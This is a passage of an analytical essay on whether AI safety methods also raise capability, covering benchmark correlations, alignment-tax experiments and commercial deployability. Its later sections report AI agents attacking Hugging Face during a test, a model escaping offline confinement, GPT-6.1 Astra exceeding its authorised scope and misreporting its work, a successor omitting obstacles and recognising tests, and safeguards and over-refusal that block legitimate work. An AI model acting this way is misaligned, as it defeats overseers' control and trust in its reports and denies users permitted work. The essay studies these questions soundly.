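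Choi and colleagues also tested 27 models built for particular countries, and some of these looked safe because they were incapable. Jailbreaks succeeded against the French model CroissantLLM only 8.0% of the time, but 62.9% of its answers were irrelevant or incoherent and only 29.1% were proper refusals. CroissantLLM also scored close to chance on Global-MMLU, and the team excluded about a fifth of its responses, mostly because the prompts were too long for the model.

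AgentHarm has a similar problem because it counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 had the best AgentHarm score of the 18 models in Wang and colleagues' comparison, though it labelled nearly every harmless R-Judge record as unsafe. Including many weak models in a sample can therefore make capability appear to reduce safety, because weak models score as safe when they attempt harmful tasks and fail. Counting refusals and failures separately would remove much of this confusion.

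### Safety benchmarks often measure different things

A capabilities correlation is measured for a single benchmark. Applying it to a whole area of research, such as bias or refusal, is reasonable only if the benchmarks in that area rank models in roughly the same order.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested this with 56 benchmarks and 53 models. They grouped the benchmarks by the concept each was designed to measure, with four concepts for capability and seven for safety. They excluded four benchmarks on which the models hardly differed and four with formatting problems, then compared the models' rankings on the remaining 48.

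Scores on capability benchmarks mostly correlated with one another, and reasoning tests correlated with knowledge tests about as strongly as with other reasoning tests. Safety benchmarks correlated much less. Within the categories of refusal, bias and unsafe-content detection, the correlation between two benchmarks was often close to zero or negative. The results were similar for models released before and after October 2024. A concept like bias may have several largely unrelated parts, so Desai and colleagues don't conclude that the safety benchmarks are badly made. Either way, a model's score on one bias benchmark is a poor predictor of its score on another.

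Some benchmarks correlated more strongly with tests of a different property than with tests of the one they were meant to measure. BBQ, the bias benchmark on which Ren and colleagues got opposite results for ambiguous and unambiguous questions, has an accuracy score and a bias score. Desai and colleagues averaged the absolute correlations between BBQ accuracy and reasoning benchmarks, then subtracted the same average for bias benchmarks. The difference was 0.15 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23), so BBQ accuracy behaves more like a test of reasoning than of bias.

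In one BBQ question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell from the passage. A model might answer "John" because of a stereotype or because it reasons badly, and either error lowers the accuracy score by the same amount. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report when they release a commercial model, so a company that improved its model's reasoning could report less bias without having worked on bias.

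The same test supported the original label of OR-Bench, which measures the tendency to refuse harmless requests (over-refusal). Its rankings were much closer to those of other over-refusal benchmarks than to those of any group of capability benchmarks, with differences of −0.62 to −0.52.

Benchmarks can also rank models similarly because they share a format. Among tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared scoring format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as a shared concept did. One multiple-choice test of refusal ranked models more like other multiple-choice tests than like refusal tests in which models write their own answers. If a safety test and a capability test are both multiple-choice, the shared format could therefore account for part of a high capabilities correlation. Researchers could check for this by converting the safety questions to another format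 and recalculating the correlation.

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, approached the question through individual test items. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for human exams, estimates a hidden ability for each test-taker and a difficulty for each question. In the version they used:

chance of a safe response = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

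Here θ is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the question separates models with ability just above *b* from those just below. The team tested 192 models on eight safety benchmarks, then used the 134 models with complete scores to look for a few common factors behind the eight estimated abilities.

A single number describes a model's capability fairly well but its safety poorly. One factor explained only 47% of the variation in safety scores, while three explained 77%. As a rough comparison, a single component explained 71% of the variation in Ren and colleagues' capability scores, though with a different statistical method.

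Fonseca Rivera and colleagues call the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Strictness and truthfulness were almost unrelated. Strictness includes tests that reward opposite behaviour. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which reward refusing harmful requests, had a correlation of 0.89. Each had a correlation of around −0.7 with OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look suspicious. A developer can raise HarmBench and SORRY-Bench scores by making a model refuse more requests of every kind, which requires no improvement in capability and makes the model less useful.

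The third factor is the least certain. It rests on two benchmarks, AdvBench and Health-ORSC, which are the only two of the eight that the team scored by searching answers for set phrases. They may agree partly because they share this scoring method, much as in Desai and colleagues' results. One of the statistical checks supported only two factors, and the team says it cannot clearly decide between two and three.

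These three factors come from safety scores alone. To find out how much each depends on capability, someone would have to compare each factor separately with a capability score. An average over all eight benchmarks would be much less useful, because gains in strictness would partly cancel losses on over-refusal.

### When capability really does make models safer

Critics of the safetywashing analysis can point out that some safety properties ought to improve with capability. A model that understands instructions better should make fewer dangerous mistakes, and a car that recognises pedestrians more reliably should hit fewer of them. A sound test of either property would correlate strongly with capability, so a strong correlation doesn't show that the test fails to measure safety, or that a reduction in risk isn't real because it came from a better model.

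Ren and colleagues can accept most of this, because they agree that such properties matter and only advise leaving them to capability researchers. But a property can improve consistently with capability and still improve far too slowly, so whether this advice is sound depends on the slope and spread of the scores as well as the correlation.

The current score matters too. Suppose a system is acceptable for some use once it scores 95% on a safety benchmark. On one benchmark, the best model scores 85% and progress in capability adds 5 points a year, so models will reach 95% in two years without safety research. On another, the best model scores 40% and progress in capability adds 3 points a year, so reaching 95% would take more than 18 years. Both benchmarks could have a capabilities correlation of 95%. Safety research on the second could be very valuable, but a rule against working on highly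 correlated benchmarks would exclude it.

PropensityBench shows that models' scores can change a lot while their ranking stays nearly the same. Sehwag and colleagues repeated their test after giving the forbidden tools harmless-sounding names, without changing what the tools did or the warnings against them. The share of scenarios in which models used the forbidden tool rose from 46.9% to 64.2% on average, and from 15.8% to 59.3% for OpenAI's o4-mini. Yet the rank correlation between the 12 models' scores in the two versions, calculated from the published figures, is 0.93. Any rank correlation with capability would therefore be similar in both versions, even though the models behaved much worse in the second.

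A benchmark that correlates highly with capability can also partly measure something that capability doesn't determine. Choi and colleagues compared how often models recognised a cultural problem in a short, direct question and in a longer request that mentioned it in passing. GPT-5.4 and xAI's Grok 4.20 recognised almost the same share of problems in the direct questions, 84.9% and 83.9%. In the longer requests, GPT-5.4 pointed out 64.4% and Grok only 25.4%. Knowledge can't explain much of that gap, since both models had shown they knew most of the customs. The test has a correlation of 0.84 with Global-MMLU, but research that taught Grok to mention what it already knew could raise its score a great deal with little or no spillover.

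This also limits what researchers can achieve by adjusting safety scores for capability. The adjustment makes sense for finding out what safety research contributed. But it would discard information useful to someone choosing a model, because a model that is safe thanks to its capability protects its users just as well as one that is safe for other reasons.

### Which results need a closer look

The correlation can affect spillover indirectly, because a benchmark score that rises steeply with capability can draw researchers towards methods with more spillover. Suppose one method directly adds 4 points to the score and doesn't increase capability, while another directly adds 1 point to the score and 5 points of capability. If each point of capability adds 0.2 points to the score, the first method raises the score by 4 and the second by 2. If each point of capability adds a full point, the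 second method raises the score by 6, and researchers competing for the best score would choose it over the first.

This is a reason to check such work more carefully, and the slope can help determine how much checking a particular result needs. Dividing a reported safety gain by the slope gives the capability gain that would be enough to explain it. In the earlier example, a method added 5 points on each of two benchmarks, with slopes of 16 and 1.6 points per standard deviation of capability. On the first, a capability gain of 5/16, or about 0.3 standard deviations, could explain the whole result, and a new training method might produce a gain of that size. On the second, it would take a gain of about 3.1 standard deviations, which would usually lift an average model above every other model in the sample. The calculation assumes that the slope across models also applies within one model,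 so it can identify suspicious results but can't prove that capability gains caused them.

Researchers can compute a benchmark's correlation with capabilities before a project begins, as long as enough models have scores on it. Much safety research has no such benchmark. A screen based on correlations would have missed the work on induction heads that helped inspire Mamba, because that work was not meant to improve a safety score. Such a screen would also miss a method that attracts customers without making the model more capable.

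For these reasons, the correlation is a poor substitute for an estimate of leakage. The proposed fund would use it as one, paying only for projects whose correlation is below a fixed ceiling. In the five-model example, the fund would reject the method with no spillover because the benchmark's correlation was 0.9 when the researchers applied. It might also pay for a method that boosts capability if nine unusual models or a badly chosen metric gave the benchmark a low correlation. A funder can use a high correlation to decide which applicants must report a fixed model's capability with and without their method, but a low correlation is not a good reason to excuse the others.

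## Before-and-after tests of a single safety method

The direct way to measure how much capability a safety method adds is to build the same model with and without it, then compare the two versions.

### Two differences and a ratio

Both versions start from the same base model. One gets the safety method, and the other, the control, gets the same amount of compute and data without it. If S is a safety score and C a capability score, the results are:

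ΔS = S(with) − S(without)

ΔC = C(with) − C(without)

A positive ΔC is spillover, and a negative ΔC is an alignment tax. Many studies save money by testing one model before and after safety training. Only the second version has had the extra training, so ΔC includes effects that any further training would have. For instance, if all the safety examples are short, the model may lose accuracy because it has learned to be brief. Training a control on equally short but harmless examples would test for this.

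Chance and the choice of grader can also distort the result. To guard against both, *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* repeats each training run with three random seeds and uses a different language model as grader from the one whose scores guided the training. It also tests the models on tasks they did not train on.

Dividing the two differences gives a safety-to-capability ratio, ΔS/ΔC. Suppose a method adds 10 points of safety and 0.2 points of capability, for a ratio of 50. If a repeat of the experiment gives −0.2 for capability, the ratio becomes −50, although the two results are practically the same. When the safety gain is tiny, very different results can give similar ratios. A method that adds 0.1 points of safety has a ratio of 0.05 if it adds 2 points of capability and 0.005 if it adds 20. Both ratios are close to zero, although the spillover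 is ten times larger in the second case.

It is better to report both differences with their margins of error. A funder who needs one number can calculate ΔS − X × ΔC, where X is again the gain in safety needed to offset a one-unit gain in capability. If X is 1, the two runs of the first experiment give 9.8 and 10.2.

### What RLHF did to test scores

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) measured the alignment tax of InstructGPT in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They compared GPT-3 with a version trained only to imitate good answers and two versions also trained with reinforcement learning. The table gives scores for the largest models (175 billion parameters), with a few worked examples in each prompt.

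| Benchmark | GPT-3 | Imitation only | RLHF | RLHF with pretraining mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (reading) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (reading and arithmetic) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| RTE (inference from a text) | 61.4 | 70.0 | 71.1 | 76.5 |

RLHF alone lowered four of the five scores. The last column shows the scores after the team's fix, which alternated reinforcement learning with further training on text like GPT-3's original training data. In tests on the smallest model, raising the penalty for drifting from its starting point, even to 100 times the usual level, did not restore the scores.

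The repair worked less well without worked examples in the prompt. In that setting, GPT-3 scored 27.5 on DROP and the repaired model scored 15.2. The imitation-only model scored 15.8, so imitation training alone was enough to produce a loss of about this size. The measured tax therefore depends on the control, and is about 12 points against GPT-3 but almost zero against the imitation-only model.

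The extra text also doubled reinforcement learning time. But the whole run used only 1.6% as much compute as GPT-3's original training, so giving the control equal compute would hardly have changed the comparison.

Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) applied RLHF to models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They averaged each model's accuracy over seven tests of knowledge, common sense and text completion. RLHF made the small models much less accurate. The two largest became more accurate when the prompt contained no worked examples, and stayed about as accurate when it did. They warn that extrapolating from small models could lead to wrong conclusions about alignment training. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) had already found, in *A General Language Assistant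 as a Laboratory for Alignment*, that modest alignment interventions did not harm large models' performance.

Size may not be the whole explanation. Bai and colleagues collected their human feedback mostly on answers from 52-billion-parameter models, so the training data may have suited large models better. In tests without worked examples, RLHF lowered the HellaSwag score of OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model from 78.1 to 74.3, while Anthropic's much smaller model improved on the same benchmark. Differences in the two companies' data and training procedures evidently mattered too.

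### The safety tax on reasoning models

Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering, have renewed interest in this trade-off under the name "safety tax". In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three reasoning models with 32 billion parameters, each on 1,000 safety examples. DirectRefusal, one of the two sets of examples, pairs harmful questions with a short, fixed thought and a refusal. The other, SafeChain, contains long chains of thought. In the table, safety is the percentage of 1,000 harmful questions that the model did not answer harmfully, and capability is accuracy on GPQA's science questions.

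| Model | Safety data | ΔS | ΔC | ΔS/ΔC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1 | DirectRefusal | +59.6 | −23.2 | −2.6 |
| s1.1 | SafeChain | +29.6 | −7.1 | −4.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | DirectRefusal | +44.4 | −15.2 | −2.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | SafeChain | +8.6 | −1.0 | −8.5 |
| LIMO | DirectRefusal | +28.3 | −14.6 | −1.9 |
| LIMO | SafeChain | −1.0 | −8.1 | +0.1 |

The only positive ratio comes from the worst result, in which LIMO became both less capable and slightly less safe. The ratio of −8.5 depends on two questions out of 198. If the DeepSeek model had answered four more questions correctly after training, the ratio would have been +8.5.

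An average across benchmarks can also depend heavily on a few questions. SafeChain lowered s1.1's average accuracy on three benchmarks from 63.4% to 56.3%. Almost half of that 7.1-point drop comes from three of the 30 questions on AIME24, a mathematics competition.

DirectRefusal's effect is far too large to be due to chance. It reduced s1.1's average to 32.5%, below the 40.8% that the underlying model scored before reasoning training. The model may have learned from the examples to stop thinking early. Huang and colleagues did not train a control on harmless questions with equally short thoughts, so they can't tell how much of the loss came from the safety content.

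Later work suggests that much of the safety tax comes from a mismatch between the safety examples and the model's own writing style. Huang and colleagues suspected this because SafeChain, whose examples came from another DeepSeek model, reduced their DeepSeek model's reasoning ability so little. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tests this by rewriting the safety examples to fit the model before training. Compared with plain fine-tuning, this improved average reasoning accuracy by 30.2% for DirectRefusal and 21.2% for another dataset while preserving safety. Larger mismatches also led to greater losses of reasoning ability.

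*Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) adds a second cause, which is that ordinary fine-tuning disturbs general reasoning by making a model imitate every word of somebody else's answer. Its alternative trains the model on its own answers and concentrates the changes on the few words that decide whether an answer is safe. This improved the trade-off between safety and reasoning.

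The loss therefore depends heavily on how developers train for safety. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) nevertheless defines the safety tax as something that fine-tuning on safety data "will inevitably" cause, though Bai and colleagues' large models are a counterexample. The survey also notes that a slight loss remained after the repairs it reviews. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), which describes a method meant to improve safety without reducing reasoning performance, uses a more neutral definition. It calculates the change in reasoning performance and counts only a fall as a tax. A study that reported only the tax would record zero for every method that raised capability, and so would miss the cases that matter for spillover.

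### Agents

Safety training can reduce capabilities even more in agents, which must complete several steps in a row. Sun, Liu and Weng (2026), in *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents*, fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on AgentAlign, a dataset of 18,749 examples. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) says that AgentAlign combines refusals of harmful requests with ordinary tool-use tasks to teach agents which requests to refuse. The share of harmful tasks that the model handled safely rose from 44% to 91%, but its success rate fell from 64% to 17% on a test of long tool-use tasks and from 86% to 65% on a simpler one. Sun and colleagues add that an earlier finding of minimal loss from this dataset came from an easier test of usefulness.

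Safety also improved without retraining when the same model first completed twenty ordinary tasks in the conversation. It then handled 72% of the harmful tasks safely. Its success rate rose slightly on the long tasks, to 65.5%, and fell by about 3 points on the simpler test.

An agent can in principle be both safe and helpful, for example by gathering information and then offering the user clear options. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* included examples of this in its training data, but training for both goals did not make the models behave this way. That suggests a fault in the training method more than a conflict between the goals.

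*AgentBoundary* (2026) reports a better outcome, using a particularly careful control. Its safety method is a plug-in model that corrects the agent's reasoning before the agent acts. The study compares agents with no plug-in, an untrained plug-in and a trained plug-in. The untrained plug-in is the control, which separates the effect of the training from the effect of having a second model check the work. Training improved both safety on disguised harmful tasks and usefulness on difficult harmless ones for all four agents tested.

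In *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, Li and Zhao (2026) argue that refusal training is the wrong tool for agents because it reduces capability without improving security. They think developers should instead restrict what an agent has permission to do. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, notes that studies of the tax measure different aspects of it, and recommends measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming a loss. The evidence supports that advice. The large losses reported by Huang and by Sun come from models with 32 and 4 billion parameters, and may overstate the tax on frontier models if Bai and colleagues' trend still holds.

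### New capability or elicitation

A positive ΔC can mean that the method taught the model something new. It can also mean elicitation, in which the method only brings out what the base model could already do. One way to tell them apart is to let both versions try each problem many times. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in *k* attempts is:

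pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

Suppose safety training raises *p*, the chance that a model solves a task in one attempt, from 5% to 40%. With one attempt, the gap between the trained model and the control is 35 points. With 100 attempts, the control has a 99.4% chance of succeeding at least once and the gap almost disappears, so the control already had the ability. If the control's *p* is zero, the gap remains regardless of the number of attempts. The boundary between having and lacking the ability isn't sharp, because a control with a *p* of 0.1% has only a 9.5% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts, but a 63% chance in 1,000.

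Researchers have mostly used this test on training meant to improve reasoning. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) finds that the base models could already produce all of the trained models' lines of reasoning, and could solve some problems that the trained models no longer could. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training can extend reasoning beyond the base model's by giving the model a little guidance from a teacher on problems at the edge of its ability, then applying reinforcement learning. This procedure raised success within 256 attempts more consistently than reinforcement learning alone.

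Sampling can mislead if the control has a poor prompt. Bai and colleagues applied RLHF to a 52-billion-parameter model that had already trained on Python code. Their feedback data contained hardly any programming, yet the model solved more programming problems than before, whether it had one attempt or 100. The original model already had this ability, since it did slightly better than the RLHF model when its prompt included a couple of code examples. Without that comparison, the sampling results would look like new capability.

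A still stronger control is a model fine-tuned for ordinary usefulness, with as many examples and as much effort spent choosing settings as the safety-trained model had. If the two perform equally well, the gain came from fine-tuning in general. Ouyang and colleagues came close to this design. Their human graders preferred InstructGPT's answers to plain GPT-3's 85% of the time, but only 71% of the time when GPT-3 had a carefully chosen prompt. They also fine-tuned GPT-3 on two public collections of instructions, using about a million examples from each. Graders preferred InstructGPT to these two models 78% and 79% of the time, so neither prompting nor this fine-tuning fully matched it.

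Eliciting an ability the model already had can still count as spillover, because it can give users a capability they would otherwise have lacked. The safety method adds little if a developer would have elicited the ability by other means.

### Spillover outside the two models

Some safety research produces no second model to compare. The work on induction heads that helped inspire Mamba didn't change the networks it studied, so ΔC is undefined. Evaluations don't change a model either, but other people can train on their tasks. ToolEmu, for example, tests agents with requests that are easy to carry out in a dangerous way. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* used the same tasks to train models for helpfulness alone, which made them less safe than safety-trained models.

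A method can also have spillover even if the experiment finds none. The benchmarks may not cover the skill that improved, or the gain may appear only in larger models or in other people's work. RLHF lowered most of the InstructGPT scores in the table above, but it plausibly sped up AI development through the investment that followed ChatGPT.

### How an alignment tax can vanish

A measured tax applies only to the version of a method that was tested, and developers have a strong reason to improve on that version. Ouyang and colleagues removed most of InstructGPT's losses before publishing. The data-rewriting method for reasoning models appeared less than a year after Huang and colleagues described the problem. Some methods start with a low tax. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) adds artificial texts about well-behaved AI during a model's initial training and reports only a marginal effect on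 general capability.

Developers can also decline a method that makes their models worse, which limits how far an alignment tax slows frontier progress. Suppose further work on a method is equally likely to leave it with a ΔC of −4 or +4. The average is zero, but if developers use the method only when ΔC is positive, the expected effect on their models is +2. Safety rules or public pressure could force them to use it even when ΔC is negative, which would bring the expected effect back towards zero.

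Both Ouyang and colleagues and *Alignment Pretraining* expect developers to favour methods with a low alignment tax. Tests of all published methods therefore probably understate the spillover from the methods in wide use.

The repairs may also have spillover. A technique that keeps a model from forgetting mathematics while it learns to refuse dangerous requests could probably do the same while it learns law or medicine. A test of the original safety method would miss this effect, and a later test of the improved version would not show how to divide the credit between the people who invented the method and those who repaired it.

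## Gains in commercial deployability

Deployability is the extent to which a company can release and sell a system, given its reliability, how well people can control it, the legal exposure it creates and the safety tests it must pass. A safety method can speed up AI development without raising any capability score if it turns a model the company couldn't sell into one it can. Any gain in capability comes later, from what the company does with the extra revenue.

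### When a model becomes worth using

Suppose a firm wants an AI agent to process invoices. Each correctly processed invoice saves $5 and the agent gets 95% of them right, so it saves $4.75 per invoice on average. But once in every 1,000 invoices it does something nobody authorised, such as changing a supplier's bank details, which costs the firm $10,000. That is an average loss of $10 per invoice, so the firm is better off without the agent. If we ignore running costs, a firm gains from using an agent when:

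*p* × *v* > *q* × *L*

Here *p* is the chance that the agent completes a task, *v* is the value of a completed task, *q* is the chance of a harmful failure, and *L* is what such a failure costs the firm.

A safety method that cuts harmful failures to one in 10,000 reduces the average loss to $1 per invoice, so the agent now earns the firm $3.75 per invoice. The agent still gets 95% of invoices right, so an accuracy test would show no change.

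The firm breaks even at a failure rate of 4.75 in 10,000. A method that brings the agent's failure rate below that creates a sale. Reducing the rate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 adds only 90 cents per invoice. The commercial gain therefore depends on how often the model failed before and how much each failure costs, so the same method could be worth a lot to a bank and almost nothing to someone drafting birthday messages.

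Better adherence to instructions and authorised scope lowers *q*. Legal exposure is part of *L*, but the law can also determine whether a company may sell a model at all. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June 2026 and later asked for an injunction to stop the company from deploying new models without outside safety checks, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*. If a court granted the injunction, a method that helped a model pass such a check could be worth all the sales that depended on passing.

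### What to measure

User preference is the easiest part of the chain to test. Ouyang and colleagues found that graders preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. InstructGPT models also followed explicit constraints in instructions more reliably, which matters to a business building a product on them. Running costs rise roughly in line with model size, so a company could give people answers they liked better at far lower cost.

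Graders' preferences are only an indirect measure of revenue. The graders were not spending their own money, and a customer may like a model's answers but refuse to let it send emails unsupervised. Other measures are more closely related to what a company earns.

| Link in the chain | Measure | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Better behaviour | User preference; rate of unauthorised actions | Tests may differ from real use |
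| More uses | Share of planned uses blocked by safety concerns | Firms' stated reasons are often vague |
| Earlier release | Days from finished model to release | Marketing and chip shortages also cause delays |
| Fewer incidents | Legal fees, refunds, staff time, halted training | Companies rarely publish these costs |
| More revenue | Sales compared with a forecast made before the fix | Price cuts and new features also raise sales |
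| More compute | Spending on training | The money may come from investors |

Suppose a company's customers have planned 100 equally valuable uses for its model. Sixty are running, safety concerns block ten, and cost or poor performance blocks the rest. If a safety method unblocks three of the ten, revenue rises by 3/60, or 5%. Researchers can collect these numbers by surveying business customers, but a firm may give "safety concerns" as its reason when the model is inaccurate or the project was never popular. Researchers would learn more by asking which failure stopped the project, then checking whether the firm went ahead after the developer fixed it.

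It is easier to count incidents than to estimate their cost. OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). That number doesn't show how many contracts the company lost or how much staff time it spent responding.

Some safety measures make a product harder to sell. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warned that the safeguards on its GPT-6 Astra model would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. If a monitor flags a developer's task on OpenAI's API, the task stops. A customer who loses a long job this way has a less useful product, even if the model is unchanged.

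Training a model to stay within its limits can reduce such interruptions, because a model that doesn't attempt unauthorised actions is less likely to trigger a monitor. OpenAI built simulated tests with decoy targets to see whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, tried to reach the decoys in 56% of tests when it ran without its production safeguards, while GPT-6 Astra never did. Before crediting a method with a gain in deployability, a researcher should compare the whole product with and without it, including the time customers lose to false alarms.

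### What 5% more revenue buys

Suppose a safety method raises the AI industry's revenue by 5%, and companies spend 5% more on training compute as a result. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, the conversion formula gives:

12 × ln(1.05) / ln(15) = 0.2 months, or about 7 days

The gain is small because, at that rate, the industry's effective compute grows by 5% every week anyway. A different growth rate would not change the result much. A 5% increase would take 10 days if effective compute grew 5.5-fold a year, and 5 days if it grew 30-fold.

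The link between revenue and compute matters more, and it may be weak. If one company's model becomes more dependable, some of its new customers will come from rivals, so the industry's revenue will grow by less than that company's. Companies may also have set their training budgets years ahead, or be unable to buy more chips at any price.

| Assumption | Extra training compute | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|
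| Compute rises in proportion to revenue | 5% | 7 days |
| Half the new sales come at rivals' expense | 2.5% | 3 days |
| Half come at rivals' expense, and only half of training spending depends on revenue | 1.25% | 2 days |
| Investors raise spending by twice as much as revenue rises | 10% | 13 days |
| Chip makers cannot increase production | 0% | None |

Higher revenue can also help a company raise more money from investors. OpenAI was raising funds at a valuation of $1.25 trillion in November 2026, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). If investors value the company in proportion to its revenue, 5% more revenue lets it raise 5% more for the same stake. The effect is larger if a popular product convinces investors that the market is bigger than they thought, which is the idea behind Habryka's $10 billion estimate for ChatGPT.

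The 7-day figure also assumes that compute stays 5% higher than it would have been, but that increase may not last if rivals soon find the same fix. The gain may take years to appear, because a company has to earn the money and then build something with it.

### OpenAI's pauses and the model it shelved

OpenAI interrupted training twice in 2026 and cancelled one release, all because of concerns about what its models might do without permission. These decisions are useful evidence of how much safety concerns can hold back a company whose models are already highly capable.

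The first pause followed an incident in July, when hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI stopped some frontier training for two weeks while it improved its network controls and monitoring. It then continued smaller-scale work but did not restart a large reinforcement learning run until 28 August.

The second pause began after a research model OpenAI had designed to work offline reached a public chatbot on 20 September. A monitor alerted the company after 15 minutes, and the training run stopped about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. OpenAI then suspended training, evaluation and tool use for its most powerful models. It resumed reinforcement learning and internal use after 11 days, on 1 October, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training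 after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

The cancelled release involved a different model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to launch in October. In internal tests, the model sometimes exceeded its authorised task without checking back, and sometimes misreported what it had done. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems: "For anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off." Jain also said the model had become less likely to give up on hard tasks, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*.

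A more persistent agent would probably score higher on a benchmark that counts completed tasks. A method that kept GPT-6.1 Astra within its authorised scope would not have raised that score, and might have lowered it if the model had completed some tasks by taking unapproved steps. In that case, a before-and-after test would have shown an alignment tax, even though the method made the model fit to sell.

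OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October. It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, so its customers waited 17 to 47 days longer for a new version. A method that fixed the failures in time would have saved them that wait.

The effect on later capability would have been much smaller. Suppose GPT-6.1 Astra would have raised OpenAI's revenue by 5%. Losing that increase for 47 days would cost the company 0.64% of a year's revenue. If training compute fell by the same proportion, the conversion formula gives a delay of less than a day. Some of the lost sales may have gone to Anthropic, which launched its Sonnet 5.5 model on the day the cancellation became public. OpenAI could still learn from the shelved model, since it planned to keep the underlying system and train it further.

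The training pauses could have mattered more, because they directly delayed the development of new models. They lasted about 25 days in total, so better containment might have saved OpenAI up to that much time, not counting the longer wait for the large run. It would probably have saved less, since the first pause covered only some training and staff could do other work in the meantime. The pauses would have slowed progress at the frontier even less if OpenAI's rivals carried on as before. Still, a method that made both pauses unnecessary could plausibly have sped up OpenAI's research by more than the 7 days in the revenue example.

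It is less clear that OpenAI fixed what was wrong with GPT-6.1 Astra. According to the company's safety report, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. Inaccurate reporting was one of the reasons OpenAI gave for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra.

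The report also found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test could pass and still be dangerous in use, so these results are weaker evidence of safety than they would be for a model that couldn't tell tests from real use.

Tests by different organisations can also give conflicting results. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra stayed within its authorised scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol. But according to Mint, the UK government's AI Security Institute found Astra more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks on a simulated software supply chain. If passing the developer's own tests is enough for a release, researchers can make a model more deployable by improving its test results without making it much safer.

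Nearly all the evidence about why OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra comes from OpenAI, which had reasons to appear careful. It was facing the Florida lawsuit, and a Senate subcommittee was about to hold a hearing on rogue AI agents. Fear of bad publicity may have influenced the decision as much as concern about harm. Either way, a better-behaved model would have been easier to release, but a company under less scrutiny might have launched Astra as it was.

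### Whether commercial gains should count

Critics of safety research at AI companies argue that its commercial value helps pay for more dangerous systems. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* (Remmelt, 2024) lists commercialisation as one of four reasons to expect such work to do harm, because methods for inspecting and aligning models can also support engineering. On this view, a method that makes today's agents profitable speeds up the development of their successors, even if it works as intended.

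A safety method can also lead a company to release a system that is still too risky. Suppose each harmful failure by the invoice agent costs people outside the firm $50,000, in addition to the firm's own loss of $10,000. The safety method makes the agent ten times safer, and the firm now gains $3.75 per invoice, but outsiders lose an average of $5, so society loses $1.25. Without the method, nobody would have used the agent, and these losses would not have occurred.

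This happens because the method lowers the risk enough for the firm to accept it, but not enough to make it acceptable to everyone affected. If the firm also had to pay for the outsiders' losses, failures would cost it an average of $6 per invoice and it would not use the agent. With only one failure in 100,000 invoices, the average cost would fall to 60 cents and everyone could gain. The harm in this example therefore comes from weak liability as well as from the safety method.

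Liability helps less with a disaster too large for any company to pay for. If safety methods work well on today's systems, companies and governments may take that record as evidence that the next system will be safe too, even though it could fail in a new way. *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative* quotes Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the funder Open Philanthropy, as saying that even alignment research affects policy, partly through "how tractable it looks".

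"Capability" can mean what a system can do or what people can get done with it, and the case against counting commercial gains as spillover starts from this distinction. A method that keeps an agent within its authorised scope lets people get more done with the agent and may reduce the harm it does on its own. Treating every gain in what people can get done as spillover would count against most successful alignment research.

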